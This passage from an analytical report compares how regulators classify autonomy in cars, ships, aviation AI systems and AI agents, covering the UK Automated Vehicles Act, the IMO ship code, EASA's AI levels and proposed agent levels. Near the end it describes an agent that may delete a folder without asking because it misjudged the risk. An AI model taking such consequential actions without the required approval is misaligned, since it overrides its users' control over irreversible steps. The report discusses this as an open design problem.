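On 15 December 2025, the ministry issued its first two permits for Level 3 cars on the Chinese scale. One went to a Deepal saloon made by Changan, for congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing. The other went to an Arcfox saloon from the BAIC group, for up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. Designated companies were to operate the cars in a pilot programme, so the feature did not go on general sale. Drive Pilot had wider limits, and private buyers could order it. This was the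 position at the end of 2025, when the draft standard could still change.

### Whether stricter rules reduce the gain from under-declaring

In the earlier calculation for California, a company that saved $30 million by under-declaring and risked a $100 million penalty broke even at a 30% chance of detection. That saving is the difference in compliance costs between the two levels. If new rules for driver assistance cost the company $12 million (another invented figure), declaring the lower level saves only $18 million, and the break-even chance of detection falls to 18%.

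Where both levels need type approval, declaring the lower one also gives a company less of a head start on sales than it does in California. And because the authority examines the car before sale, it has a better chance of catching a false declaration before the company has earned anything from it.

Stricter duties at the lower level reduce the gain from declaring too low a level, but they don't remove it. A maker that declares SAE Level 2 still avoids the expensive duty to ensure that the car drives safely while nobody is watching the road.

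The rules for driver assistance are also becoming more permissive in one respect. In October 2025, BMW Group (2025) announced approval under Regulation 171 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they stay attentive. That is more than twice the top speed of the SAE Level 3 system that BMW was about to drop. An April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let systems omit prompts to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

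Each such change makes SAE Level 2 more attractive to buyers and gives them less reason to pay for SAE Level 3. It also means that keeping drivers attentive depends mostly on the camera, which the drafters of Regulation 171 concede can't directly detect daydreaming.

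## British cars and autonomous ships: attempts to regulate without declared levels

A carmaker in Germany effectively declares a level when it chooses which regulation to apply under. In Britain, a minister will decide whether a particular car can drive itself, and where. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) sets the test for that decision without using SAE levels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began with four numbered degrees of autonomy, but its new code for autonomous ships describes who or what operates each function.

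### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if whoever designed or adapted it intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

The first condition resembles design intent in J3016. The second has no counterpart there, because an SAE level does not depend on performance. The Cybercab would probably meet the first condition, but Tesla would still have to satisfy the minister on the second, about which critics such as Bryant Walker Smith have doubts.

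The minister must publish a statement of safety principles, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

A car can pass the test on motorways and fail it in cities, so each authorisation specifies the feature, the places and circumstances in which it may drive, and one of two modes. A user-in-charge feature needs a person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control, while a no-user-in-charge feature does not. According to the official notes quoted in Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a user-in-charge feature can drive for only part of a journey.

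These modes do not correspond to SAE levels. A motorway system that could always bring itself to a safe stop would be SAE Level 4, but in Britain it would probably be a user-in-charge feature, because somebody has to drive the car after it leaves the motorway.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted a single line

The Act grew out of a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022) recommended "a clear distinction" between features that only assist drivers and those that are self-driving. The joint report discusses the SAE levels, but the commissions built their scheme on a new vocabulary and three new legal roles: the authorised company, the user-in-charge and the operator of journeys without a user-in-charge.

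SAE levels alone could not have supplied that distinction. After a crash, a court needs to know whether the person in the driving seat was responsible for the driving. A level describes the roles the maker intended, but not whether the car is good enough for the law to excuse that person. The Commissions would have an authority decide this before the car went on the road, according to the Scottish Law Commission's summary of the report.

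The difference is clearest for cars at SAE Level 3. A German driver must take over even without a prompt if the conditions for using the system obviously no longer hold. A British user-in-charge generally keeps legal protection until the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out, so one who is reading and fails to notice roadworks before then has not yet done anything wrong.

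### One car, from application to crash

Before a company can sell a car that drives itself on motorways while its owner reads, the car needs type approval, as it would in Germany. According to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the car can then go forward for authorisation, a separate decision on whether it is self-driving.

A company must act as the "authorised self-driving entity". It has to be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and it is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If a software update makes the car less safe, the company has to deal with it, whether or not the change would count as a new level.

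The minister will rely heavily on what the company discloses, so the UK Parliament made it a crime to give false or misleading safety information or to withhold required information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

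When the owner switches the feature on, she becomes the user-in-charge. She is not liable for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding. She is still the driver for other purposes, so she must be licensed and sober, and she remains responsible for unpaid tolls. These duties apply even if she moves to the back seat.

Suppose the car meets roadworks it cannot handle and issues a "transition demand", a request for the owner to take over within a set time. The Act doesn't specify a number of seconds, so this example uses ten. The car must keep driving safely during that time and cope safely if the owner never responds.

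| When the car commits a driving offence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Before any demand | The company |
| Within the ten seconds, with the car still driving | The company |
| Just after the owner takes over, because of something the car did earlier | The company, unless the owner also drove less well than a careful and competent driver would |
| After the ten seconds, with no response from the owner | The owner, unless the car failed to deal with the situation as its authorisation requires |

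The case just after a takeover resembles the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, where the driver took control moments before the impact. That car had only driver assistance, so a British court would treat the driver as responsible throughout. In an authorised car, the driver could argue that the system had handed over control when nobody could have prevented the crash. An owner relying on this protection must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the ten seconds had not run out, so the car's records would be important evidence.

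The company's liability is regulatory. The minister can order it to change the system, compensate road users or pay a fine, but it does not receive penalty points. Regulations may link the maximum fine to the company's turnover, so the penalty can grow with the revenue from early sales.

The minister can suspend the car's authorisation after a single traffic offence by the car, or on suspicion while making enquiries. The suspension can take effect as soon as the company receives notice, far sooner than in Texas.

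Injured people do not have to wait for any of this, because under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer compensates them directly without proof that anyone was at fault.

If the car were a driverless taxi, a licensed operator would also have to oversee each journey and respond to problems. Suppose the taxi's software correctly reports a fault, but the operator's staff ignore the alert and the taxi blocks a junction. If the staff's failure alone caused the offence, the minister can penalise the operator but not the company behind the software. If the company also contributed, the minister can act against both.

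Using a driverless vehicle without an authorised feature or a licensed operator is a crime, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. Unlike the Texas law, the ban also covers private owners, who would need an operator to oversee every trip.

### Names that imply self-driving

The Act creates two marketing offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The minister can reserve particular words or symbols for authorised vehicles, and a business that uses them to sell any other car commits an offence. The second offence is promoting a product in a way likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

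For the confusion offence, courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot drive itself, so a company cannot defend its advertisement by arguing that its software is good enough. The prosecution also does not need to show that any buyer was actually confused, which is the evidence Tesla says was missing in California. Tesla's repeated warnings might still help it in Britain, where a company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion.

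People could argue at length about whether the word "Supervised" stops the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" from being confusing. The argument would be much shorter if the minister reserved the term "self-driving", because the offence would then depend on the use of the term itself.

### What is in force in late 2026

None of the provisions described so far took effect when the Act became law in May 2024. Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare in September 2026, reports that full implementation still depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The government is aiming for 2027.

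The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect. Ministers must also set the requirements for authorised companies, the licensing rules for operators, the maximum fines and the list of reserved words. The worked example therefore shows how the scheme should operate, but nobody yet knows how strict it will be in practice.

Companies can already run supervised services. Wilson (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*, reports that Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, have launched a supervised taxi service in London. Under the Act, a taxi is not travelling autonomously if a person in it is watching the road and ready to step in, however advanced the software is.

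### The IMO's four degrees

International shipping rules assume that a ship has a crew on board. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), three IMO committees began reviewing those rules in 2018 to see how they would apply to autonomous ships. The IMO used four degrees of autonomy for this review.

1. At degree one, seafarers on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support.
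2. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
3. At degree three, people elsewhere control the ship and there are no seafarers on board.
4. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and acts by itself.

The IMO added that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage. The degrees also mix two properties. Degrees two and three differ in whether anyone is on board, while degrees three and four differ in who makes the decisions. A crewless ship that a person steers by hand from an office is at degree three, yet its software may do less than a good autopilot on a degree-one ship.

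### From degrees to modes of operation

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, which covers cargo ships. The text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). None of the code's 44 definitions is for a numbered degree of autonomy. It defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". The old categories still appear in publicity such as Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships*, which describes a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control with or without a crew, to full autonomy.

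The code itself uses "modes of operation". A mode describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. The shipowner or another applicant has to set out the modes in a document called the concept of operations. For each mode, the document must state which functions are autonomous or remote, which person or software performs them, who supervises, and where everyone is. It must also explain when and how the ship changes from one mode to another.

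This is far more detailed than a level. The code divides navigation into four tasks: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. If each task can be assigned to the crew, remote staff or software, navigation alone has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible arrangements, too many for four degrees of autonomy to distinguish.

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, reviews the concept of operations, a risk assessment and test results before approving the ship. Surveyors then inspect the ship every year. A software update that could affect the system's safety or compatibility may require another survey. The flag state may also need to revisit its approval if a control centre approved for one ship starts running a second. The first ship and its software would be the same, but each remote operator would have less attention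 to give it. Few level schemes would detect this kind of drift.

### One voyage in three modes

Suppose a cargo ship leaves port with a crew, lets them off at sea, crosses under remote control and picks up another crew before it arrives.

| Stage | Under the old degrees | Who navigates | Where the master is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | One | Crew on board | On board |
| Passage | Three | Staff at a remote operations centre | At the centre |
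| Arrival | One | Crew on board | On board |

A single degree for the whole voyage would be wrong for part of it. The rules for degree one would not cover the remote passage, and the rules for degree three would apply as if no crew were aboard, even while the crew was working in the harbour.

The code concentrates on handovers. A ship must always have exactly one human master, although different people can be master at different stages. Before taking command, a new master must have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship. Both the ship and the centre must show clearly where control lies, and two places must never have control at once.

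The code doesn't set a number of minutes for the handover. If it took 15 minutes (an invented figure) at 14 knots, the ship would travel about 6.5 kilometres. The crew would have to start well before the ship reached busy water, whereas a driver on a German motorway may have about ten seconds to take over.

If the remote centre loses contact during the passage, the ship must enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested, such as holding its position where that is safe. The centre also needs its own certificate for each ship it runs, and its staff must be at least as well qualified as officers at sea.

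If anyone is on board, such as an engineer who stays for the passage, the code requires the master to be on board too, even if the remote staff do all the steering. The same rule applies as soon as the arrival crew boards, so the boarding party has to include a master who is ready to take command.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

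### One threshold still needs a judgement

A sceptic could object that Britain has only moved the classification problem to a single threshold. Someone must still decide whether a car is self-driving, and the answer depends partly on what its designers intended. The two modes also create three categories in practice: cars that are not self-driving, self-driving cars that need a user-in-charge, and self-driving cars that do not.

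An authority now decides on evidence instead of accepting the maker's label, which is a good safeguard against over-declaration. Whereas a company in Texas can put a driverless taxi into service by signing a form, in Britain the minister must first be satisfied that the taxi can drive safely in the places named.

But the evidence will be thinner than the reply suggests. Britain has very roughly one road death for every 200 million vehicle miles. A company would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet's death rate is no higher. A thousand test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years to do that. The minister will therefore have to rely on simulations, data on less serious crashes and the company's own analysis. These leave plenty of room for judgement, which is why the penalties for false information are so severe.

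The reply is much weaker against under-declaration, because the authority has nothing to decide if a company never applies. The company can sell a capable system as driver assistance, tell customers to supervise it, and stay outside the authorisation scheme. In 2016 Uber argued that its test cars fell outside California's permit law because a driver was watching them. That argument failed in California but would largely succeed under the British Act.

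In Britain, such a company cannot advertise its car as self-driving, and its customers remain responsible for everything the car does, so they cannot safely spend the journey reading. These limits make under-declaration less profitable without making it illegal. They will deter it best if customers value the legal right to look away, but weak demand for SAE Level 3 cars in Germany suggests that many do not yet.

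The ship code also has a threshold, because it applies only when the flag state finds the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient. For ships that meet it, a detailed concept of operations avoids much of the trouble with degrees of autonomy, but it is harder to use. A harbour official who reads "degree three" knows at once that the ship has no crew on board, while a concept of operations may take hours to study and is difficult to compare with another ship's.

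Shipowners can also choose where to register, so an owner who expects a difficult review may look for a more lenient flag state. The code slightly limits later changes of flag, because the ship's certificate lapses and the new state must satisfy itself that the ship complies, but it doesn't limit the owner's first choice.

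## European aviation: how an applicant classifies its own AI system

European aviation uses a numbered scale, unlike the IMO's code for autonomous ships. Its levels describe authority, meaning whether the human or the machine can decide something without the other's approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and much of the equipment around them, set out the scale in *Concept Paper Issue 02* (2024), its guidance for systems that use machine learning. As under J3016, the company proposes the level, but it does so while seeking approval, so EASA can challenge the level before anyone flies with the system.

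### Four functions and a definition of authority

EASA started from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Sheridan had co-written the ten-step scale of 1978, which rated a decision as a whole. The later model divides a task into four functions, and designers can automate each to a different degree.

For an aircraft on a converging path with another, information acquisition means detecting the other aircraft, and information analysis means working out that the paths will cross. Decision-making means choosing to climb rather than turn, and action implementation means climbing. A cockpit system might do the first two and leave the rest to the pilot.

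EASA then added a measure of how much control the human keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval. It separates the upper levels of the scale using four terms that describe how the human oversees an automatic function.

| EASA AI level | What the system does | What the human can do | Human's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Decide and act | Full |
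| 1B | Helps with a decision | Choose among the options | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically on "directed" decisions | Cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under "supervised" conditions | Intervene in every action, though the system takes some decisions fairly independently | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts under "safeguarded" conditions | Override selected decisions after an alert, when safety or security requires it | Limited |
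| 3B | Decides and acts "non-supervised" | Nothing, because nobody is involved | Not applicable |

Directed and supervised systems are easy to confuse because the human can stop any action in both cases. The difference is that the human can also check each decision a directed system makes, while a supervised system makes some decisions by itself. The human and the supervised system have to keep a shared picture of the situation so that the human knows when to step in.

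This scale and J3016 can classify similar machines very differently. SAE International asks who drives and who handles the fallback. EASA asks who can overrule whom, and covers failures and operating conditions in separate parts of its guidance.

### The rules for choosing a level

Under Objective CL-01, the applicant should classify its system and give "adequate justifications". By then, the applicant should have listed the people who will work with the system and the high-level tasks they will perform with it, and described how each task will be shared. The level follows largely from those descriptions, so a reviewer checking the level has to start with them.

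EASA limits the applicant's discretion. An applicant in doubt between two levels should assume the higher one. When several levels apply to one system, the highest counts, based on the system's full capability. Suppose an assistant displays nearby traffic, suggests a new route and can also fly that route automatically while the pilot watches. The display alone would be Level 1A and the suggestion Level 1B, but the whole assistant is Level 2A, even on a flight where the pilot uses only the display. The same rule would greatly affect a general-purpose agent whose user can change its permissions, because the agent would be classified by the broadest permissions the user could grant.

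The classification is also static. EASA contrasts its AI levels with automation levels, which can change between phases of a flight or when equipment fails. An AI level stays the same because it determines what the applicant has to prove during development, which can't be redone during a flight.

EASA also tells applicants not to split a system into small functions when classifying it, because this can produce too high a level. For example, a traffic display might contain a learned filter that discards false radar echoes many times a second. No pilot supervises the filter, so by itself it would look like Level 3B, but the display as a whole only informs the pilot and belongs at Level 1A.

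Johnson and colleagues objected in 2011 that a machine's autonomy level depends on the size of the task. EASA addresses much of this objection by fixing the size of the task, which applicants should describe at the highest level at which the human and the system interact. But applicants still draw the boundary of the system and decide how to word the tasks, so a company that wanted a low level would gain more from wording the task carefully than from disputing the definitions.

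An applicant may well want a lower level, since higher levels bring more objectives. The rule that the higher level applies in cases of doubt helps counter this, but a determined applicant can report no doubt. The rule works better when a reviewer applies it, because the reviewer can point to an ambiguity and leave the applicant to explain why the higher level does not apply.

### An approach assistant, a virtual co-pilot and a drone fleet

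Before landing, a pilot has to slow the aircraft, extend the flaps and lower the landing gear at the right times. A machine-learning assistant could work out this sequence and carry it out once the pilot agrees. EASA gives this kind of assistant as an example of Level 2A. The pilot makes the decision and can stop the actions, but the system performs them. The assistant would be Level 1B if it only recommended settings for the pilot to make, and Level 1A if it only predicted the aircraft's speed at the runway.

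Level 2A also includes a system that decides on its own to continue an automatic landing, provided that the pilot can overrule it and go around. This is quite different from the other arrangement at the same level, where the human decides first, because here the pilot has to object in time.

EASA's example for Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. It talks with the pilot in ordinary language, works towards the same goals and can redistribute tasks during the flight. In a shared descent, the system might control speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA says the pilot does not interfere with the throttles in this arrangement. But the pilot must still be able to do so, because Levels 2A and 2B both require that the pilot can intervene in every action.

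The virtual co-pilot reaches Level 2B because it shares authority over decisions and can change who does what. Conversation alone would not be enough. If designers had fixed the division of tasks in advance, the system would fit Level 2A better.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, has long opposed flying airliners with fewer than two pilots on the flight deck. It argues that two pilots check each other's work and that one can take over if the other falls ill. Level 2B does not capture this concern, because it describes how authority is split between the system and the remaining pilot, not whether a second pilot has been removed. A virtual co-pilot could be Level 2B whether it works beside two pilots or replaces one of them, so the safety assessment has to address the difference.

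The drone fleet is Level 3A. One operator watches many drones and ends a drone's flight when an alert appears. The company might argue for Level 2B because the operator can take control of any drone. But suppose there are 20 drones and each changes course or speed every 30 seconds (both figures are invented). The operator then faces a new action every 1.5 seconds on average, which is too fast for anyone to oversee every action, even with that control.

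In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question suits the drone fleet well, and examiners can test the answer in a simulator.

A company would also benefit from classifying the fleet at too low a level. Issue 02 contains objectives only for Levels 1 and 2, so a company that declares Level 3A has no settled list of objectives to meet. Who would be responsible is also an open question. EASA treats accountability as unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, where the human user is responsible for the operation, but expects to reconsider it once a system has full authority.

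### How the possible harm changes the obligations

An AI level gives little indication of what happens if the system fails, so EASA combines it with an assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could cause. For equipment on aircraft, development assurance levels run from DAL A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to DAL D, where the effect would be minor. Air traffic systems have a similar scale, from SWAL 1 to SWAL 4.

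EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality. A Level 1A display can be safety-critical if trusting a wrong picture would lead a pilot to fly into danger, while a Level 2B system might handle a trivial task.

The AI level determines which objectives are relevant. Some apply from Level 1A, others only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B. The assurance level determines whether the applicant must satisfy each relevant objective with independent checking, must satisfy it without independent checking, or may decide whether to satisfy it at all. The maker of a dangerous Level 1A display therefore does not have to meet any objective that EASA reserves for human-AI collaboration, but can face stricter checks on training data and testing than the maker of a harmless Level 2B system.

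The more demanding of these objectives may require the applicant to show that its data represent the intended operating conditions, that the model remains stable when inputs change slightly, and how far its performance will carry over to new data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy such objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. Researchers have used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Such proofs are an advance on testing, but they cover only the properties that someone thought to specify.

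Because experience is short, EASA initially limits how critical a machine-learning component can be.

| Type of learning | Aircraft equipment | Air traffic systems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, from labelled examples | DAL C or D only | SWAL 3 or 4 only |
| Unsupervised, from unlabelled data | DAL D only | SWAL 4 only |

EASA accepts supervised learning at DAL C but not at SWAL 2, although its list of objectives places the two levels in the same column. Aircraft designers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for parts when independent parts back each other up, but EASA forbids such reductions inside a machine-learning component.

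For the worst risks, these limits matter more than the AI level. If the failure of a virtual co-pilot's learned component could be catastrophic and the component needed DAL A, EASA would not accept it under Issue 02, whether the applicant declared Level 2A or 2B. An aviation applicant that argues for an AI level one step lower is still subject to the criticality limits, whereas a Californian carmaker that persuades the regulator its system is SAE Level 2 avoids the permit rules altogether.

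### When pilots stop checking

Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval, so the system's behaviour cannot change through further learning in service. But a crew that has accepted many good suggestions may stop cross-checking new ones, much as the volunteers in the Volvo trial began to take their hands off the wheel. The AI level would remain the same, since it describes what the human is able to do.

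EASA relies on monitoring to find such changes. The applicant should set targets and thresholds in advance to show whether its design assumptions still hold, record the necessary data, and review events in service. If the designers assumed that pilots would reject bad suggestions, the records could show that pilots now accept nearly everything. This is better than the American arrangement for cars, where NHTSA mostly learns about inattention from crashes, but it works only if the applicant chose to record something that reflects attention.

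Under another objective, applicants should ensure that a system carries "no risk" of over-reliance. Evidence from cars suggests that nobody can promise this for a system that works well. A target for how often pilots catch errors deliberately introduced during training would be easier to check.

### Automatic functions without an AI level

EASA classifies only systems that contain machine learning, and it tells applicants to exclude any tasks within them that are done only by people or by subsystems without machine learning. Conventional autopilots, which have landed airliners in fog for decades, therefore have no AI level, while a learned display that only sharpens the pilot's view of the runway is Level 1A. This makes the levels a very poor way to rank aircraft by autonomy.

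Excluding conventional software makes sense because engineers can trace it back to written requirements, and aviation already has detailed methods for checking it. The AI levels determine only the additional work that machine learning requires.

Systems that combine a neural network with conventional software are harder to classify. Suppose a network recommends continuing a landing or going around, and conventional software carries out the recommendation without waiting for the pilot. The applicant could say that the network only supports a decision, which is Level 1B, and that the automatic step belongs to software outside the classification. EASA could reasonably reply that the high-level task is to decide about the landing, and the pilot no longer makes that decision. But the applicant can still argue the point because the classification excludes conventional software. EASA could prevent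 this by telling applicants to include any conventional software that acts directly on a model's output.

### Who tunes the radio

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A has a different problem, which is visible even in an ordinary radio-tuning system. The system suggests the next frequency, the pilot presses a button to accept it, and the system tunes the radio.

According to EASA's overview of the scale, the human implements all actions at Level 1, so this system would be Level 2A. The detailed guidance is at first consistent with this, because "support" leaves the chosen action solely to the user. But in a note directly below, EASA allows automatic action at Level 1, depending on how the applicant plans to use the system, and calls such action irrelevant to the AI level. EASA then assigns automatic action after a human decision to Level 2A. It also gives the acceptance of a suggested radio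 frequency as an example of Level 1B.

The size of the task doesn't clearly reconcile these passages, because EASA gives no minimum number of steps. Tuning a radio is one small action, whereas configuring an approach takes several, and EASA refers to a "course of actions" at Level 2A. But it uses the same phrase for the choices a pilot makes at Level 1B.

In practice, the in-doubt rule puts such a system at Level 2A, which may add work for a fairly harmless device. Two companies with identical systems could also declare different levels if one relied on the overview and the other on the note. The arrangement is common, and EASA describes it as a way to handle failures, in which the system proposes a remedy and acts once the user confirms it. A clear rule would have to specify whether approval followed by automatic action always means Level 2A.

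### What binds an applicant

The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and EASA describes its contents as objectives that anticipate future requirements. However, EASA can make them binding on the applicant in a particular project through a special condition, which is an additional requirement for a product with unusual features. In its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

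EASA began turning the guidance into general rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and consulted on it for three months. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, guidance, and acceptable ways of complying. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it covers data-driven AI and prepares for requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teaming, the subjects of Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as not tied to any particular technology.

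EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take those requirements into account, which leaves room to adapt them.

Even a final version of these specifications would not be enough on its own, because detailed specifications are technical standards that EASA adopts itself, and they rank below the European regulations that impose duties on airlines, manufacturers and air traffic services. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In the terms of reference for this work, EASA lists binding regulations that it may amend, including those on pilot licences, air traffic controllers and aerodromes.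 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

### Proposed Issue 03

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, also as guidance, and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue extends the framework to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Adding it narrows the gap in coverage of systems without machine learning, but ordinary hand-written software still has no AI level.

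The scale now has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user and without a link to decision-making. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, explains that direct contact separates Level 1 from Level 0. The definition seems clear for a program that tidies sensor data in the background, but less clear for one that sorts maintenance records, because a mechanic may never look at a part that the program ranked last. The level would depend on whether that counts as a link to a decision.

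For Level 3, EASA proposes two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. The drone operator works this way, so human intervention depends on the system detecting its own problems. Under delegated oversight, an independent system replicates human monitoring.

EASA intends both arrangements to meet the AI Act's demand for effective human oversight. Delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 14, which refers to oversight by "natural persons". EASA can reply that aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, and that an independent monitor may notice a fault faster than a bored operator would. That may be a good safety argument, but it would be more candid to call delegated oversight a substitute for human oversight than a form of it.

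The new issue covers language models. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* had already listed them under hybrid AI, which combines different techniques. The blog post adds that EASA would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. But EASA restricts the framework to AI for specific jobs in defined contexts, and says that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

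These positions are consistent if EASA approves a use rather than a model. A company could build a language model into a device that turns a pilot's spoken request into a proposed radio frequency, and seek approval for that device alone. The model's other capabilities would still be a problem. Issue 02 already tells applicants to analyse the unused functions of an off-the-shelf model and prepare to deactivate them. That is feasible for a network that recognises runways, but nobody can list everything a large language model can do. The applicant would probably have to restrict the model's inputs and which of its outputs the rest of the aircraft accepts.

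The proposal would also let an EASA board lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant shows that its AI makes an operation safer overall. The board could not do this for the most catastrophic failures, and EASA would set a floor. There is a good case for this, since a rule that counts only the harm from failures can keep out a system that would prevent more accidents than it causes. But the applicant needs evidence of the safety benefit before the system has flown much. EASA would let companies gather some of it in "shadow operations", where the AI runs alongside the normal operation. These trials can show what the system would have advised, but much less about how pilots would behave once they relied on it.

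### The American alternative

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance on certifying AI, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) has no scale like EASA's. The FAA instead distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and matches scrutiny to risk.

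The FAA also advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with people. EASA, by contrast, writes of teams, collaboration and shared awareness, although it concedes that a machine has only a "representation" of the situation. Under the American approach, applicants have no AI level to misdeclare, but they get less warning of when a change in the pilot's role will require new evidence. That warning is the most useful thing about EASA's step from Level 1B to Level 2A.

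## AI agents: proposed levels and an attempt to assign them

EASA can classify an AI system because the applicant has to describe what the system will do and who will work with it. The maker of a general-purpose agent, which plans and acts through software tools on many kinds of task, often can't describe either. The word "agent" also has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition stresses independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses a language model that directs its own process and choice of tools. Several groups have still proposed autonomy levels for agents, and one has tried to assign levels to products on the market.

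### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. It names each level after the user's role. It illustrates the levels with a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and receives the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

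| Agent level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the report, and the agent suggests searches or summarises articles | Planning, and a say before any action |
| L2 | Collaborator | The two divide the tasks in a shared plan and work in parallel | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Giving detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
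| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for a password, a failure or a consequential step | Approving such steps, and choosing in advance which ones need approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can read its activity log | An emergency off switch |

The difference between L3 and L4 can be small. An L3 agent writing a report might ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it. Based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their two examples of L5 were research systems.

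### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. A simple program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, even though its only tool is a calculator.

This is clearly true of the controls, since a company can add an approval step without changing the model. It is less true of how well the controls work. An L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and that takes capability. A developer can design an agent to ask before doing anything risky, and it may still delete a folder without asking because the model did not classify the deletion as risky. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem.

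As in J3016, the level follows from a designer's decision, but here the product shows more evidence of that decision. An outsider can check whether an agent has an approval prompt or lets the user take over, but can't tell from driving a Tesla whether the company plans to make FSD driverless. It is harder to check whether users understand their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

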